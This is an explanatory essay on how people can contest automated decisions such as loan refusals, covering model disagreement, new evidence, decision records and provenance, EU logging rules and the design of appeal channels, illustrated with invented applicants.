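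The bound matters only if the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. Being easier to explain doesn't make that model more likely to be right about Rui, but past outcomes could show that it is. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to test two models against each other. Suppose one model gives a group of past borrowers an average repayment probability of 94%, and the other gives 86%. If 93% of them repaid, the second model is wrong about that group, and the bank can correct it. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) explains that each correction can only improve accuracy, and that repeating the process eventually brings the models into near agreement.

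If two models disagree widely, enough data can show which is more accurate. But a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to, so it has the least data on the kind of applicant it refuses. Even if the models nearly agree, that may not help Rui, because estimates of 0.895 and 0.905 still fall on opposite sides of the bank's threshold.

Frohnapfel and colleagues would send such a case to a person. Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which they describe as a built-in appeal. In their test, compared with single scoring models of the same general type, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend the rule by the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, which doesn't carry over easily to a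 loan. Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity among the grounds that can warrant reversal, but it seems a better reason to review the refusal Rui received than to overturn it, because the bound provides so little information about that particular decision.

### Facts the model never considered

Rui has also signed a contract for a promotion that will raise his pay by €500 a month starting next month. The bank's model uses his current pay and has no input for a future raise. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if the correct decision based on the model's inputs alone would be reversed once the fact is added. If a professor accuses a student of cheating, the student might similarly produce her drafts and the document's version history.

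Huang and Grote give a medical example in which a counterfactual helps someone find this kind of evidence. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Linking veganism to fatigue is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the link doesn't apply to him. He can argue this only because he knows that the model relied on his diet and that he has thalassemia.

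The case for admitting new facts rests on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem that if the bank had a perfect model for each set of facts, adding facts would never increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. They state this for any threshold, but it holds in general only at 0.5. Suppose 92% of a group would repay and the threshold is 0.90. The bank lends to all of them, and 8% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into halves with repayment rates of 99% and 85%. The bank now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and 43% of its decisions are wrong.

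The bank would still be right to use the evidence. A threshold of 0.90 makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer, and with those costs, the evidence makes the bank's mistakes about a third less costly. So the theorem still holds if we measure costs instead of errors. But it also assumes that the bank sees the new facts for everyone, when in fact applicants choose what to send. Rui will send his new contract, but probably not a letter from a debt collector. A reviewer can deal with this by asking for related documents.

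What-if queries can't help Rui here because the model has no input for a promotion. He needs a way to submit the contract, and a reviewer who can judge how much the extra pay changes his chance of repaying and is allowed to override the model's result. Weaker evidence can be enough to change a decision when the model was less certain. If 38 of 100 comparable models already approve him, an extra €500 a month could plausibly be enough to get him approved.

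### Disputing a premise

Some researchers want software to handle part of this exchange by presenting its reasons as arguments that people can attack. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each argument starts with a weight between 0 and 1 and is linked to the arguments it supports or attacks. The software then calculates each argument's final strength from this weight and the strength of its supporters and attackers.

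In Ines's case, the claim "she has no current job" might attack "lend to Ines", with support from "the old payroll company sent no payslip after March". Ines could attack the claim that she has no job by adding "a new payroll company has paid her every month since". The software would then recalculate, weakening that claim and strengthening the argument for lending. She could also accept the premise but dispute its weight. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) works backwards from the outcome, identifying which changes in the strength of arguments would turn a refusal of credit into an approval.

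A correction can also apply to later cases, which *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) calls global contestation. If Ines's objection removed the assumption that a final payslip from one payroll company means a job has ended, it would protect her colleagues in the laundry too.

An operator still has to decide who may add arguments and who sets the weights, since an applicant who controlled both could approve her own application. The calculation cannot show whether a payslip is genuine. According to *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), current prototypes work only in constrained settings.

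### Holding operators to their own standards

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to most of this access. Its right to express a point of view could cover new evidence, and its right to an explanation could cover what-if queries and predictive multiplicity. No court appears to have read the GDPR this broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, but, as Stewart notes, it did not address whether people may test the scoring system. Operators would also have to train extra models, protect trade secrets and answer every submission, which would be expensive. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an operator that can't provide this access perhaps shouldn't automate the decision at all.

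Freiesleben and colleagues tie contestability to the operator's own principles because most disputes never reach a court. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay has little reason to resist proof that Ines will repay. This approach works best when both sides want accurate decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence, or mediate, in other cases.

The approach also doesn't challenge the bank's principles. The historical data may reflect discrimination, in which case a refusal can be epistemically correct and still unjust. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately set ethical challenges aside. For the same reason, the approach can't be used to contest the threshold. If the bank raised it from 0.90 to 0.97, Ines's payslips would still correct the record, but the refusal would stand because her true figure is 0.96.

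## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reviewed?

Ines's payslips show that she still has a job, but to show that the false entry caused the refusal, she also needs to know what the supplier's file contained on the day the software rejected her application. Suppliers update their files and banks retrain their models. By the time she appeals, her entry might correctly show 72 months and the bank might be using a newer model, in which case nobody there could work out why it had turned her down. The bank also needs the old model to answer what-if queries. It therefore has to decide what to keep before anyone complains.

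### Records from the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a decision process reviewable when the operator keeps the records that someone else would need to assess it. They take the idea from English administrative law, where courts reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether the body followed a proper process, rather than whether the outcome was right. For example, an official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and can't hand the whole decision to someone else. A judge can check much of this without understanding how a model works internally, by looking at which factors its designers chose and which data went into it. Cobbe and colleagues apply the same approach, but not the legal standards, to private firms.

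They divide the process into four stages. The first, commissioning, covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying whatever the operator doesn't build. Ines's bank would keep its reasons for automating small loans, its assessment of whom errors might hurt, and its contract with the data supplier. The contract matters because the bank may later need the supplier's help. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how software calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another company and counted as protected intellectual property. A clause that requires the supplier to answer questions and accept audits is much easier to get before the bank signs.

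While building a model, developers would record where the data came from, how they filled in missing values, which models they tried and discarded, and how they defined fairness when they tested for it. They would also record their proxies, the things they measured in place of what they wanted to know, such as time in a job as a proxy for a steady income. A reviewer could then check the note on that choice to see whether anyone had considered payroll changes, parental leave or agency work.

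The decision-making stage covers deployment, use and consequences. The bank would keep its staff procedures and, for each application, record the inputs, the output, the time, the system version and anything an employee did. It would also record how it told the applicant about the decision and what happened next. Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, since practice often differs from written procedure. If loan officers are supposed to examine every narrow refusal but confirm each one in four seconds, a reviewer could discover this only from a log of their actions.

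The final stage, investigation, covers audits and disclosures. The bank would record who examined the system, what they found, what the bank changed as a result and what it told outsiders. If one of Ines's colleagues appealed a month later, the reviewer could see from these records that the same payroll change had already caused a wrong refusal.

Cobbe and colleagues want information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people likely to ask for it. They do not call for recording everything, because too much information can hide a problem as effectively as too little. Their framework helps an operator choose what to record at each stage, but it does not prescribe a format for the record of a single decision.

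### Following one wrong entry

The bank's records go back only to the day the supplier's file arrived. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) addresses this problem. Data now passes through systems run by different organisations, and each can usually track it only within its own systems. A reading from one faulty sensor, for instance, can disrupt a whole chain of other systems without anybody tracing the disruption to the sensor. Decision provenance is the traceable history of the data and processing steps that led to a decision. Singh and colleagues also include the decision's effects.

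The entry about Ines is correct at first. The old payroll company issues her last payslip in March and passes the payroll data to the supplier. The error begins in April, when the supplier's software finds no payslip and records that her employment ended in March. The bank buys the file, and its software converts the end date into the zero that leads to her refusal. A letting agency might buy the same file and turn her down for a flat.

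With decision provenance, each organisation would record what it received, from whom, when and on what conditions, what it did to the data, and where it sent the result. A reviewer could then trace the refusal back to the zero, the zero to the end date, and the end date to the supplier's rule about missing payslips. Without the supplier's records, he could still see from her new payslips that the end date was false, but he couldn't tell whether the payroll company, the supplier or the bank had made the mistake, or who should correct it.

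The supplier could also follow the history forwards to list everyone at the hospital whose job had supposedly ended in March and every customer that had bought those entries. A single appeal could then lead to corrections for the whole laundry and for Ines's application to the letting agency.

Capturing all this is difficult. Programmers can build logging into each application, but it then captures only what they thought to include. The operating system can instead log every flow of data, which misses less but can produce an enormous and confusing log. Neither method captures an employee's reasons, so somebody has to write those down. A common standard for describing provenance, W3C PROV, already exists. Trust is probably harder to establish than the technology, because the history shows who was at fault, and each organisation holds the part that might incriminate it. Singh and colleagues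 presented decision provenance as a concept that needed more research, and left open how long organisations should keep such records and who should see them.

### A record of one refusal

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a format for the record of one decision, which Cobbe and colleagues left for later. A stranger who has only this record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, see what it can and cannot be relied on for, repeat the decision or see why nobody can, and challenge it. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it allows all four and is true.

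Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, arguing for each that at least one use fails if the answer is missing from the record. Without the last answer in the table below, for example, Ines might fully understand her refusal but have nowhere to send her payslips. The table lists all ten answers for her case, as the bank's software might have recorded them when it refused her on 14 September.

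| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | Ines applied for a loan of €9,000, asserting that she qualifies. |
| Why was the matter open? | Nobody can know in advance whether she will repay. |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Her application form, and the supplier's file of 1 September. Employment ended: March, inferred from the last payslip. Months in current job: 0. |
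| Who or what decided? | Scoring software, on behalf of the consumer credit department. No employee saw the case. |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Approve if the estimated chance of repayment is above 0.90. Model version 3.2 gave 0.81. |
| What was the outcome, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this application only. She may apply again at any time. |
| What does the outcome not establish? | That she is unemployed, or that another lender should refuse her. |
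| What must stay true for it to hold? | The supplier's employment entry is correct. |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, by running version 3.2 on the stored inputs. Repeating the supplier's inference requires its payroll data. |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | At the credit review desk, which can approve the loan, for false data, a misapplied rule or new evidence. |

The third entry shows the error. The bank's actual letter mentioned only insufficient employment history, which could have meant many things. Ines would know from the zero that the bank had a wrong figure, and from the source and the inference that a payslip from the new payroll company would disprove it.

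This record is accurate because the software did rely on a zero, even though the employment entry is wrong. Once the supplier corrects its file, the bank should update its current data about Ines, but keep the zero in the decision record and add a dated note. If the bank replaced the zero with 72, it would destroy the evidence of its mistake.

Suppose the record didn't include the model version, and the bank had since moved to version 3.3. A reviewer enters 72 months and gets an estimate of 0.93. He can't tell whether the false entry caused the refusal or the new model just gives higher estimates. He also can't look up how the old model performed in testing, or find the other people it refused. He can still approve the loan, which may be all Ines wants, but he can't show what went wrong the first time. Besides recording the version number, the bank has to keep the model itself and the code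 that turned an end date into a number of months.

Brandes intends the format for matters that nobody can settle by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. An ordinary log is enough for anything else. One of Brandes's examples is a decision that software makes by a fixed rule, which Brandes counts as unsettled partly because people can dispute the choice of rule. People can also dispute the bank's choice of cut-off, so the bank can't deny Ines such a record just because comparing a score with a cut-off is mechanical.

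### What a format check misses

A record has what Brandes calls conformance if it has the right fields, none is blank and they don't contradict one another. A program can check this. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means that the record truthfully describes how the decision was reached, which nobody can establish from the record alone. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the merits, meaning whether the decision was right, are a separate matter. Ines's record is sufficient, for example, but documents a bad decision.

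Brandes tested how much a format check catches by making 164 copies of three invented records and putting one defect in each copy. The records followed a template Brandes had written earlier, and a standard program checked the copies against it. The program rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions. Three further checks caught those 113, but this proves little because Brandes designed both the defects and the checks.

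Two other results are more informative. The template accepted a record with no claim, no rule, no reasons and no route of appeal. The five example records that Brandes originally published with the template also passed every check, even though all five described the same vague route of appeal for different kinds of decision.

A false record can also pass all four checks. In one of the invented cases, annotators had disagreed about how to label an item in a dataset, and Brandes rewrote the record so that they appeared unanimous. The record still passed and read convincingly. Only an outside source, such as the annotation platform's log, could expose the change. Similarly, a bank employee could replace Ines's zero with 72 and give low savings as the reason for the refusal. The supplier's copy of the file would still show that her job had ended in March, so provenance records that the bank doesn't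 control are also a check on its honesty.

Brandes also wrote a truthful record of a wrong decision. Software was supposed to flag certain changes to a clinical trial if someone made them after the trial began enrolling patients, but it flagged a change made before enrollment began. This record also passed the checks, but anyone who compared the two dates would find the error.

### Statements of reasons on platforms

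The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. Online platforms also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database that listed more than 4.7 billion of them in November 2026. Brandes compared the database's 35-field format with the ten questions.

The format can fully cover four of the questions: what material the platform considered, who or what decided, which rule applied, and what restriction followed. It can partly cover what someone asserted and what the outcome does not establish. It has no field for why the matter was open, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The missing field on how to challenge a decision is less serious than it looks, because the law requires the statement sent to the user to explain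 how to seek redress, though Brandes did not examine those statements. Even a complete statement may not be enough for an outside reviewer, since some disputes fail because the platform withholds the content itself.

Brandes then read 25 statements from the database, each from a different platform. Only two touched on any of the four missing questions in their free text. One of those two told a host that updating some registration details would lift the restriction. In 18 statements, the free text did not explain why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for that explanation. Most of these repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. One platform entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts.

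A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. The result also depends on how strictly the statements are read. One statement restricted an item "because it contains pre-owned products", which counts as a reason under the original rule. Under a stricter reading, adopted after 13 statements had been read but before any had been graded, it counts as boilerplate, and the count rises from 18 to 24. The statements show that platforms can fill in a required field without giving a reason, but 25 statements, nearly all from a single day, are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

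### Reasons given at the time

Suppose the bank recorded no reasons for refusing Ines, and an employee looks for some after her payslips arrive. He finds that the old model would have approved her, even with the false zero, if she had earned €400 more a month. He writes back that her income was too low. This is true of the model, but she has just answered one objection and now faces another. An operator can often find a new reason this way after someone disproves the last one.

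American courts limit the reasons a government agency can give for a decision after making it. In 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges consider only the grounds an agency relied on when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds, but may not add new ones. The Court reasoned that this makes agencies answerable for their decisions and spares others from having to respond to changing justifications. EU law also requires EU institutions to state reasons for their decisions, and treats a failure to do so as a defect whether or not the decision was lawful in substance.

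These rules apply to public bodies, but Ines's bank could adopt the same distinction. It could explain in more detail how the zero lowered her score. If it had a different reason for refusing her, it could make a new decision, with its own record and right of appeal.

One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but someone who invents reasons can also backdate the record. The bank could guard against this by having its software write each record immediately and send a digital fingerprint of it to an outside body, so that later changes would be detectable. That wouldn't help if the original entry was false, as it would be if a loan officer glanced at a score and then promptly wrote down careful reasoning that never took place.

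### What records cost

Good records contain a lot of personal information. The one for Ines covers her job and her borrowing, and her appeal would add payslips. Data protection law generally requires organisations to collect no more than they need, use it only for stated purposes and delete it when they no longer need it. But deletion can prevent a review. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, mention a police face recognition system that deleted images of people it did not recognise. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. A bank might reasonably keep full records until the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed, and only summaries after that.

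The volume of records is a problem mainly for systems that log everything. Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. A loan decision requires far less data, and the bank can store a single copy of the records of how it built version 3.2 and refer to them by number in the record of each decision.

Staff may also change what they write. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 thought the changes were positive. Some described colleagues taking more care. But 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people changing entries in bulk to meet their performance targets before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

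Forty-seven respondents said that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. A loan officer who expects her manager to count her overrides may stop overriding the model, or stop writing down her doubts. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for watching employees. A log that preserves every earlier version of an entry would make bulk changes to the records visible.

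The survey can't show how common falsification is. Its respondents came from Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and most had no more than five years' experience. They also described records of all kinds, many unrelated to appeals. The audit story is one person's account, but it gives a reviewer good reason to compare an operator's records with records kept by someone else.

### The EU's logging duty

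The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's credit. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Logs for those systems must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

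Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, and requires banks to keep the logs with the documentation they must already keep under financial services law. Ines's bank would also have to tell her that it was using a high-risk system, but neither the logging duty nor the retention rules entitle her to see the logs.

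*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging tends to capture inputs, outputs, versions and errors, but misses how people divided the work and exercised oversight. For example, a bank could log Ines's score and the model version without recording why a loan officer let the refusal stand.

The logging duty has not started yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July moved the start date for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. Under the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the duty applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not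 change. If Ines's bank makes no major changes to its present software, the duty may never apply to it.

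## How does a usable appeal channel work?

Even a complete record of the refusal won't get Ines her loan unless she knows what to answer and where to send her payslips. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on Australian administrative law, under which people can challenge government decisions. It pairs seven features of that law with questions for people who design appeals against automated decisions. The lead author chose the features based on her legal training and her work in government agencies, so the list is a sensible starting point, but nobody had tested it as a design.

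### Notice and reasons

Best practice in Australia is to warn people that an adverse decision is likely and let them respond before it is final. Ines's bank could do this by holding any application that shows no current job and asking the applicant to confirm this. This would delay some correct refusals, so the bank might do it only where the result depends on a single doubtful entry.

When a bank refuses an applicant, it has to tell her and explain how to ask for a review. The AI Now Institute reported that American states using automated systems had failed to tell people about decisions, explained them inadequately or given too little information about how to appeal. A notice can also go to an old address or sit unread in a banking app, so the bank could send it in two ways and start the appeal period on the day she receives it.

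People can miss the reason for a decision even when they have received it. On Reddit, the volunteer moderators who run each community can ban members but must let them appeal. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) built an appeals form for r/pics, a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. During a pilot, a software bug left the reason out of the ban messages sent to 4 of 88 users. But 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although their ban messages gave the reason. The researchers then changed the form so that users first had to copy the reason into it. They also sent appeals from anyone who hadn't received a reason straight to the moderators.

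The reason must also be specific enough for the person to answer it. An Australian statement of reasons should contain the findings on important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. A good decision record for Ines already contains all three, so the bank could copy them into its letter.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports what people said they would need from such a notice. In 2023 the researchers interviewed 21 people in six countries who had rented out their homes for short stays. Seven knew little about AI, seven a moderate amount and seven a lot. Each read an invented letter in which their own city said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental. The letter warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw a sheet that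 described the software and listed the features that had raised their risk score, such as the street code.

All 21 participants first wanted to know why the city had flagged them, which the list of features didn't explain. One participant asked whether the city was accusing him of renting illegally or only reporting a probability. People who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the model worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information. Those with experience in AI fairness wanted to question the model and how it was developed. The bank could therefore put its findings and evidence in the letter, and link to technical details for anyone who wants them.

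Better wording can't fix every notice. Participants who imagined they had never rented out their home struggled to think of a way to prove it. Ines can disprove a false entry with a payslip, but no single document can refute a risk score based on resemblance to other people's illegal rentals. An operator that has only a risk score should find its own evidence before it asks the person to prove anything.

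### Filing and evidence

The simplest channel is an email address or a general contact form. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for online platform moderators, this becomes impractical at scale because staff may have to work out what each message is about. A link in the notice can identify the decision automatically. The operator can also provide a page where people see which decisions they can appeal and the status of appeals they have made.

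The operator must then decide how much information to ask for. A single "appeal" button is quick, but it gives Ines nowhere to mention the change of payroll company. An empty text box has room for it, but she may not know which details matter. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues explored this choice in *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), through nine online workshops with 33 people. They recruited people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists because platforms had often wrongly removed posts by members of these groups. Participants listed the advantages and drawbacks of four arrangements: a button that requests a review, a form that shows what information counts, a community forum, and a professional agent who argues for the user. They then designed their own.

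Many of their designs helped users build an argument. One participant said that with "a blank slate" people don't know where to start. The bank could ask Ines which entry is wrong, what it should be and what documents support her, then provide a text box for anything the questions don't cover. It should also let her file first and add evidence later. Otherwise she could miss the deadline while waiting for the new payroll company to send copies of her payslips.

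The workshops produced ideas, but didn't test whether any of them worked. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, had earlier compared several appeal designs in a large online experiment. None of the designs made people feel more in control, or see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, than having no appeal did. But Atreja and colleagues point out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment is good evidence that letting people write an appeal does little for their opinion of a system if the bad result stands, but it didn't measure what they would think of a channel that sometimes reversed decisions.

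Users' opinions of a channel are an unreliable test of whether it works. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, reports that settings for controlling social media made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. What people wrote in the appeals experiment may be more useful to a designer. Besides disputing the decision, they objected to the goal of moderating content, to automation and to inconsistent treatment. If the form only lets people say that their post followed the rules, the operator will miss these complaints. A form that accepts them would let the operator pass them to whoever is responsible for the policy, while a reviewer deals with the post.

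### Deadlines and the wait

If Ines received her refusal on 14 September and the bank allowed six weeks to appeal, as in the invented letter, she would have until 26 October. A deadline lets an operator close its files, but it can exclude people who discover an error late. Ines might learn of the false entry only in December, when a letting agency turns her down too. The bank could accept late appeals based on evidence the person couldn't reasonably have had earlier.

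The operator also needs a deadline. The GDPR gives it one month to tell a person what it has done about her request, and up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. Three months is a long wait for someone selling a used car. An operator could handle urgent cases first, but it would need a fair way to identify them, or the most insistent people would be served first.

The bank also has to decide whether its decision applies during the appeal. It can't reasonably lend Ines €9,000 before deciding whether she qualifies, but it could promise her the original interest rate if she wins. She can also use the GDPR to restrict the disputed entry while the supplier checks it. The supplier could keep the entry but, with a few exceptions, couldn't use it or sell it to the letting agency.

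Someone who has lost a benefit may be evicted before she wins her appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Under Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, the agency must generally continue existing services if a recipient requests a hearing before a cut takes effect. If she loses, the agency may try to recover the cost, and the risk of debt could discourage someone with a good case from keeping her services during the appeal.

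Whether a decision should take effect during an appeal depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. An agency can try to recover a few extra weeks of benefit, but a late payment won't reverse an eviction. A post that encourages violence is different because people may copy it while the appeal is pending. A platform could hide the post but preserve it, then restore it in full if the appeal succeeds.

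### The reply and the remedy

Ines sends her payslips and gets a one-sentence reply: "We have reviewed your case and our decision remains unchanged." She can't tell whether anyone opened the attachments. In a reasoned reply, the reviewer would tell her whether they accepted that she still works at the hospital, what difference this made and, if the refusal stands, why. They would also tell her where she could take her case next.

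Some operators design reviews that make such a reply difficult. TSPA describes appeals in which the second reviewer sees little more than the first did. This keeps decisions consistent but may repeat an error from the original process. Ines's reviewer therefore needs her payslips as well as the supplier's file, and the power to act on them.

The remedy Ines can get depends on where she appeals. In Australia, people usually start with an internal review by the agency that made the decision. An outside body can then review the decision on its merits, considering the facts, law and policy, and can replace it. A court conducting judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful. It can order the agency to decide again but can't make the new decision itself. For a private system, Lyons and colleagues ask whether a reviewer can remake a decision without an input that was used by mistake.

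A full remedy would also undo the effects of the mistake. Lyons and colleagues found submissions to the Australian consultation on AI ethics that called for compensation and the reversal of harmful effects as well as new decisions. A few of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted payment for the time they would spend correcting the software's mistake. For Ines, the bank would approve the loan and the supplier would correct its entry. The GDPR then requires the supplier to tell everyone who received the false entry about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

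The correction has to last. TSPA warns that if a platform's moderators and appeal reviewers apply different standards, they can repeatedly revoke and restore the same penalty. The bank could have a similar problem if the supplier's file next month contained the zero again. A note on Ines's account could stop the software from using that entry until someone checked it.

### Why people do not appeal

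Many people never appeal. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, and Lyons and colleagues report that 230 of them had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal said they didn't know how, and others expected no response. The experience of people who did appeal suggests that this pessimism was often reasonable. Some were told they could appeal but not how, while others complained that they never got an answer or couldn't reach a human.

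The time and money an appeal takes can put people off even when they know they are right. Professional advice can cost more than the amount at stake. Yurrita's participants said their decision to seek legal advice would depend on the resources it required and the size of the fine. Someone who wrongly loses €40 of benefit might sensibly give up, and an operator that makes thousands of such mistakes would then hear about few of them.

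Appealing is harder for people who are unfamiliar with the local language or institutions. Nine of the 21 participants were not natives of the country where they rented out their home, and some interviewees thought that newcomers who didn't know how public administration worked would be at a disadvantage against a reviewer. Every participant had a university degree and was used to digital services, so the study probably understates how hard an appeal is for other people. The bank could translate its notice and form, but it would also need to accept evidence in other languages and find someone to read it.

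People may also fear retaliation because they still depend on the institution they would be challenging. Ines may need the same bank to renew her overdraft, and a benefit claimant may need next month's payment from the office whose decision she is appealing. On some platforms, reviewers consider an appellant's history, and software may reject appeals from people who have abused the system, so a user could reasonably wonder whether one unsuccessful appeal will count against the next. These user studies provide little evidence of how many people stay silent for this reason. An operator can still promise, as Moreira and colleagues ask, that an appeal won't count against the next application, and back up that promise by keeping appeal records out of the data its scoring software uses.

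Distrust often comes from experience. An artist in one of Vaccaro's workshops said he rarely filed complaints because "I just never think that I would be heard". *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* found through interviews that transgender users and sex workers in particular faced significant barriers when they tried to recover deleted accounts. Encouraging such users to appeal more often won't help much unless the platform also changes how it handles appeals.

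### Representatives, conversation and automatic reopening

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how marginalised people in India and the United States follow up on applications for public services and challenge refusals. People faced significant barriers, which they often overcame with help from lawyers or non-profit workers. The researchers call this help "accompaniment", a global health term for open-ended support through a difficult system. They want automated systems to provide more of this support by preventing refusals, communicating important information and telling people about their legal defences.

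A representative can help with several barriers at once, since she may know the procedure, speak the person's language and recognise an error from earlier cases. But the operator has to let her file for someone else and see the relevant records. Many of Yurrita's participants wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors to design an interface that helps them understand and contest the results of a welfare fraud detection system. Tools like this could help counsellors make better use of their time, though people would still need to find a counsellor.

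Live conversation helps when neither side knows which fact matters. Ines may not realise that the hospital's change of payroll company explains the false entry, but a reviewer could discover it by asking what happened in March. Workshop and interview participants both wanted to talk to a person, although their preferred channel varied with the stakes, the complexity of the case and the language. The phone shouldn't be the only channel, because some people can't call during working hours or explain themselves well under pressure. The reviewer should also send a written summary so that Ines can correct anything he misunderstood.

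Reopening cases automatically would help people who never appeal. Once the bank has traced the false entries about Ines's colleagues, it can decide their applications again without waiting for them to write in. It should ask them whether they still want the loan before paying it out, since somebody refused in September may have borrowed elsewhere by December.

Operators may resist reopening past decisions because of the work involved. TSPA notes that platforms rarely recheck past penalties after changing a policy, as there are usually too many. A known data error is often easier to deal with, because good records narrow the search for affected decisions. Reopening a decision won't reveal facts that only the applicant knows, such as Rui's promotion, so people like him would still need a way to appeal and perhaps someone to help them.

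### Abuse, delay and useful friction

An easy channel also attracts appeals with little chance of success. One submitter to the Australian consultation worried that a flurry of objections could block decision-making and prolong hardship for people waiting. Adobe warned that internal reviews could burden small businesses. Reddit moderators permanently banned more than 4.9 million users in 2021. Atreja and colleagues calculate that if only 5% appealed, volunteer moderators would have roughly 250,000 appeals to read. Some of the appeals moderators receive are abusive.

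Operators can limit repeat appeals and automatically reject appeals that are late or concern a decision they have already corrected. Both measures save time, but a strict limit on repeat appeals makes the first reviewer's mistakes harder to fix. An operator could allow another appeal only if the person has new evidence or can point to something the reviewer overlooked. The GDPR lets an operator refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but the operator must demonstrate that it is.

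Another approach is to make appeals take more effort. The form on r/pics asked banned users to describe the rule they had broken, what they had done and how they might behave differently. It also asked them to pick which of five comments the community should allow. A bot hid each appeal from moderators until the user had finished the form. Atreja and colleagues then ran a four-month experiment in 2022, randomly assigning users to this process or Reddit's ordinary one.

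About 70% of users assigned to the form gave up, as did 91% of those whose first message was toxic. Moderators saw only 30% of the appeals in the form group, yet they granted roughly as many as in the other group. This suggests that the form mostly removed appeals that would have failed anyway. But the form also gave moderators more information, which may have helped some users win. Those extra wins could have hidden the loss of users who had good cases but gave up.

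Moderators in the experiment wanted to see whether banned users had reflected on their behaviour, so a successful appeal could mean that the moderators had forgiven someone they were right to ban, rather than corrected an error. A person banned by mistake would have trouble answering questions that assume she broke a rule. Ines would have the same trouble if her bank asked how she planned to find steadier work.

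The effort an appeal demands of applicants is easier to justify when it helps the reviewer decide. Asking Ines to identify the false entry and attach a payslip helps, but making her wait on hold for an hour does not. Even useful questions can exclude people who struggle with the language or the technology, so the bank should offer help before it treats an unfinished form as abandoned. To check whether the form is keeping out many people with good cases, the bank could also give reviewers a random sample of unfinished appeals and contact those applicants for any missing evidence.

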